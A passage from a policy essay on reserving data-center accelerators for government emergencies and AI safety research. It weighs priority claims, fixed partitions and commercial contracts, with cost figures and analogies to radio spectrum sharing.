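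These dangers have to be weighed against the freedom that owners of computing now have. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, points out that a handful of companies decide who can use advanced AI through their prices, rate limits and usage policies. It says this arrangement has the advantage of speed, since a company can change its policies faster than a legislature can write a law. But a company can turn away a critic or a competitor just as fast. OpenAI's leaders could refuse the Superalignment team's requests for extra machines without explaining themselves to anyone outside the company.

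A guaranteed quota would limit that freedom and give researchers a claim that a company couldn't cancel for a product launch. *Photons = Tokens* also raises the possibility of treating AI like the telephone network, whose owners had to serve customers without discrimination. Such a rule would address unfair refusals without giving the executive branch power to preempt, but it would not give a hurricane forecast priority.

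The reach of the top tier matters more than who holds it. A customer refused by one provider can try another, but a customer displaced by a claim on every provider would have nowhere to go. In the example, the 80,000 accelerators that agencies can't claim are an important safeguard. Without such a firm limit, the government's power to cut off a rival would be worse than a developer's power to refuse one.

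### A fixed partition or a contract

A data center could instead give the 20,000 accelerators to the reserved users permanently and never lend them out. This partition resembles the exclusion zones that kept CBRS users away from the radars before the sensors were ready. No user displaces another, so there are no claims to check and no coordinator to watch. The government couldn't use the partition to cut off a company's running jobs.

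The idle time depends on who uses the partition. Agencies that needed it on 36 days a year would leave 158 million accelerator-hours idle, while safety researchers who kept it 95 percent busy would leave fewer than 9 million. A partition therefore suits steady research, as long as the researchers have enough work and staff to fill it. The public cloud proposed by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator would be a partition on a national scale, intended partly to increase competition in the cloud industry.

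The size of a partition is harder to get right. In Gan's model, a constant safety share of 14.8 percent, taken entirely from customers, left the probability of catastrophe at 57.7 percent. A share that started above a third and fell as models became more capable left it at 51 percent, with the same loss to customers. This suggests that a company should change the size of its partition at agreed milestones.

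The government could contract for first claim on a provider's machines in emergencies. ITIF's *Spectrum Sharing* (2022) recommends this approach for radio, with agencies running their communications on commercial networks whenever possible. The network's owner would have a strong incentive to manage conflicts well because it would bear the consequences of handling them badly. The argument is stronger for a data center, where one company already schedules every job.

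The government's cost depends mostly on the discount that borrowers want for accepting interruption. At $3 per accelerator-hour, the reserve's owner has to receive about $526 million a year to match what it would earn from normal sales. The next table assumes that borrowers take every hour the government leaves free.

| Borrowers' price, as a share of the normal rate | Borrowers pay | Government pays |
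|---|---|---|
| 90% | $426 million | $99 million |
| 50% | $237 million | $289 million |
| 9% | $43 million | $483 million |

Ordinary users of the University of Chicago and Argonne cluster paid the 90 percent rate in exchange for letting SPRUCE jobs displace theirs. The 9 percent rate corresponds to Google's largest spot discount. If borrowers insisted on a discount that large, the contract would save the government only 8 percent compared with renting the whole reserve all year.

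A contract also works only if the provider honors it in a shortage. If other customers offered $9 per accelerator-hour, the provider could earn an extra $2.9 million a day by refusing to hand over the machines. The penalty for refusing would have to exceed that gain, and the government should rehearse claims to make sure the machines come free. A priority rating under the Defense Production Act would be a backstop while the Act is in force. Safety researchers with little money would need a funder to buy capacity for them, as the UK's Alignment Project does by giving out cloud credits.

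One agency dealing with one data center doesn't need three tiers or a separate coordinator, since a contract covers everything. A shared scheme helps when several agencies need machines only occasionally. Five agencies with separate contracts for 20,000 accelerators each would reserve 100,000 in total. If each agency made claims on 36 days a year, independently of the others, a shared reserve of 40,000 would fall short on only about three days a year. The claims would not be independent in a national emergency, when all five agencies might need their machines on the same day.
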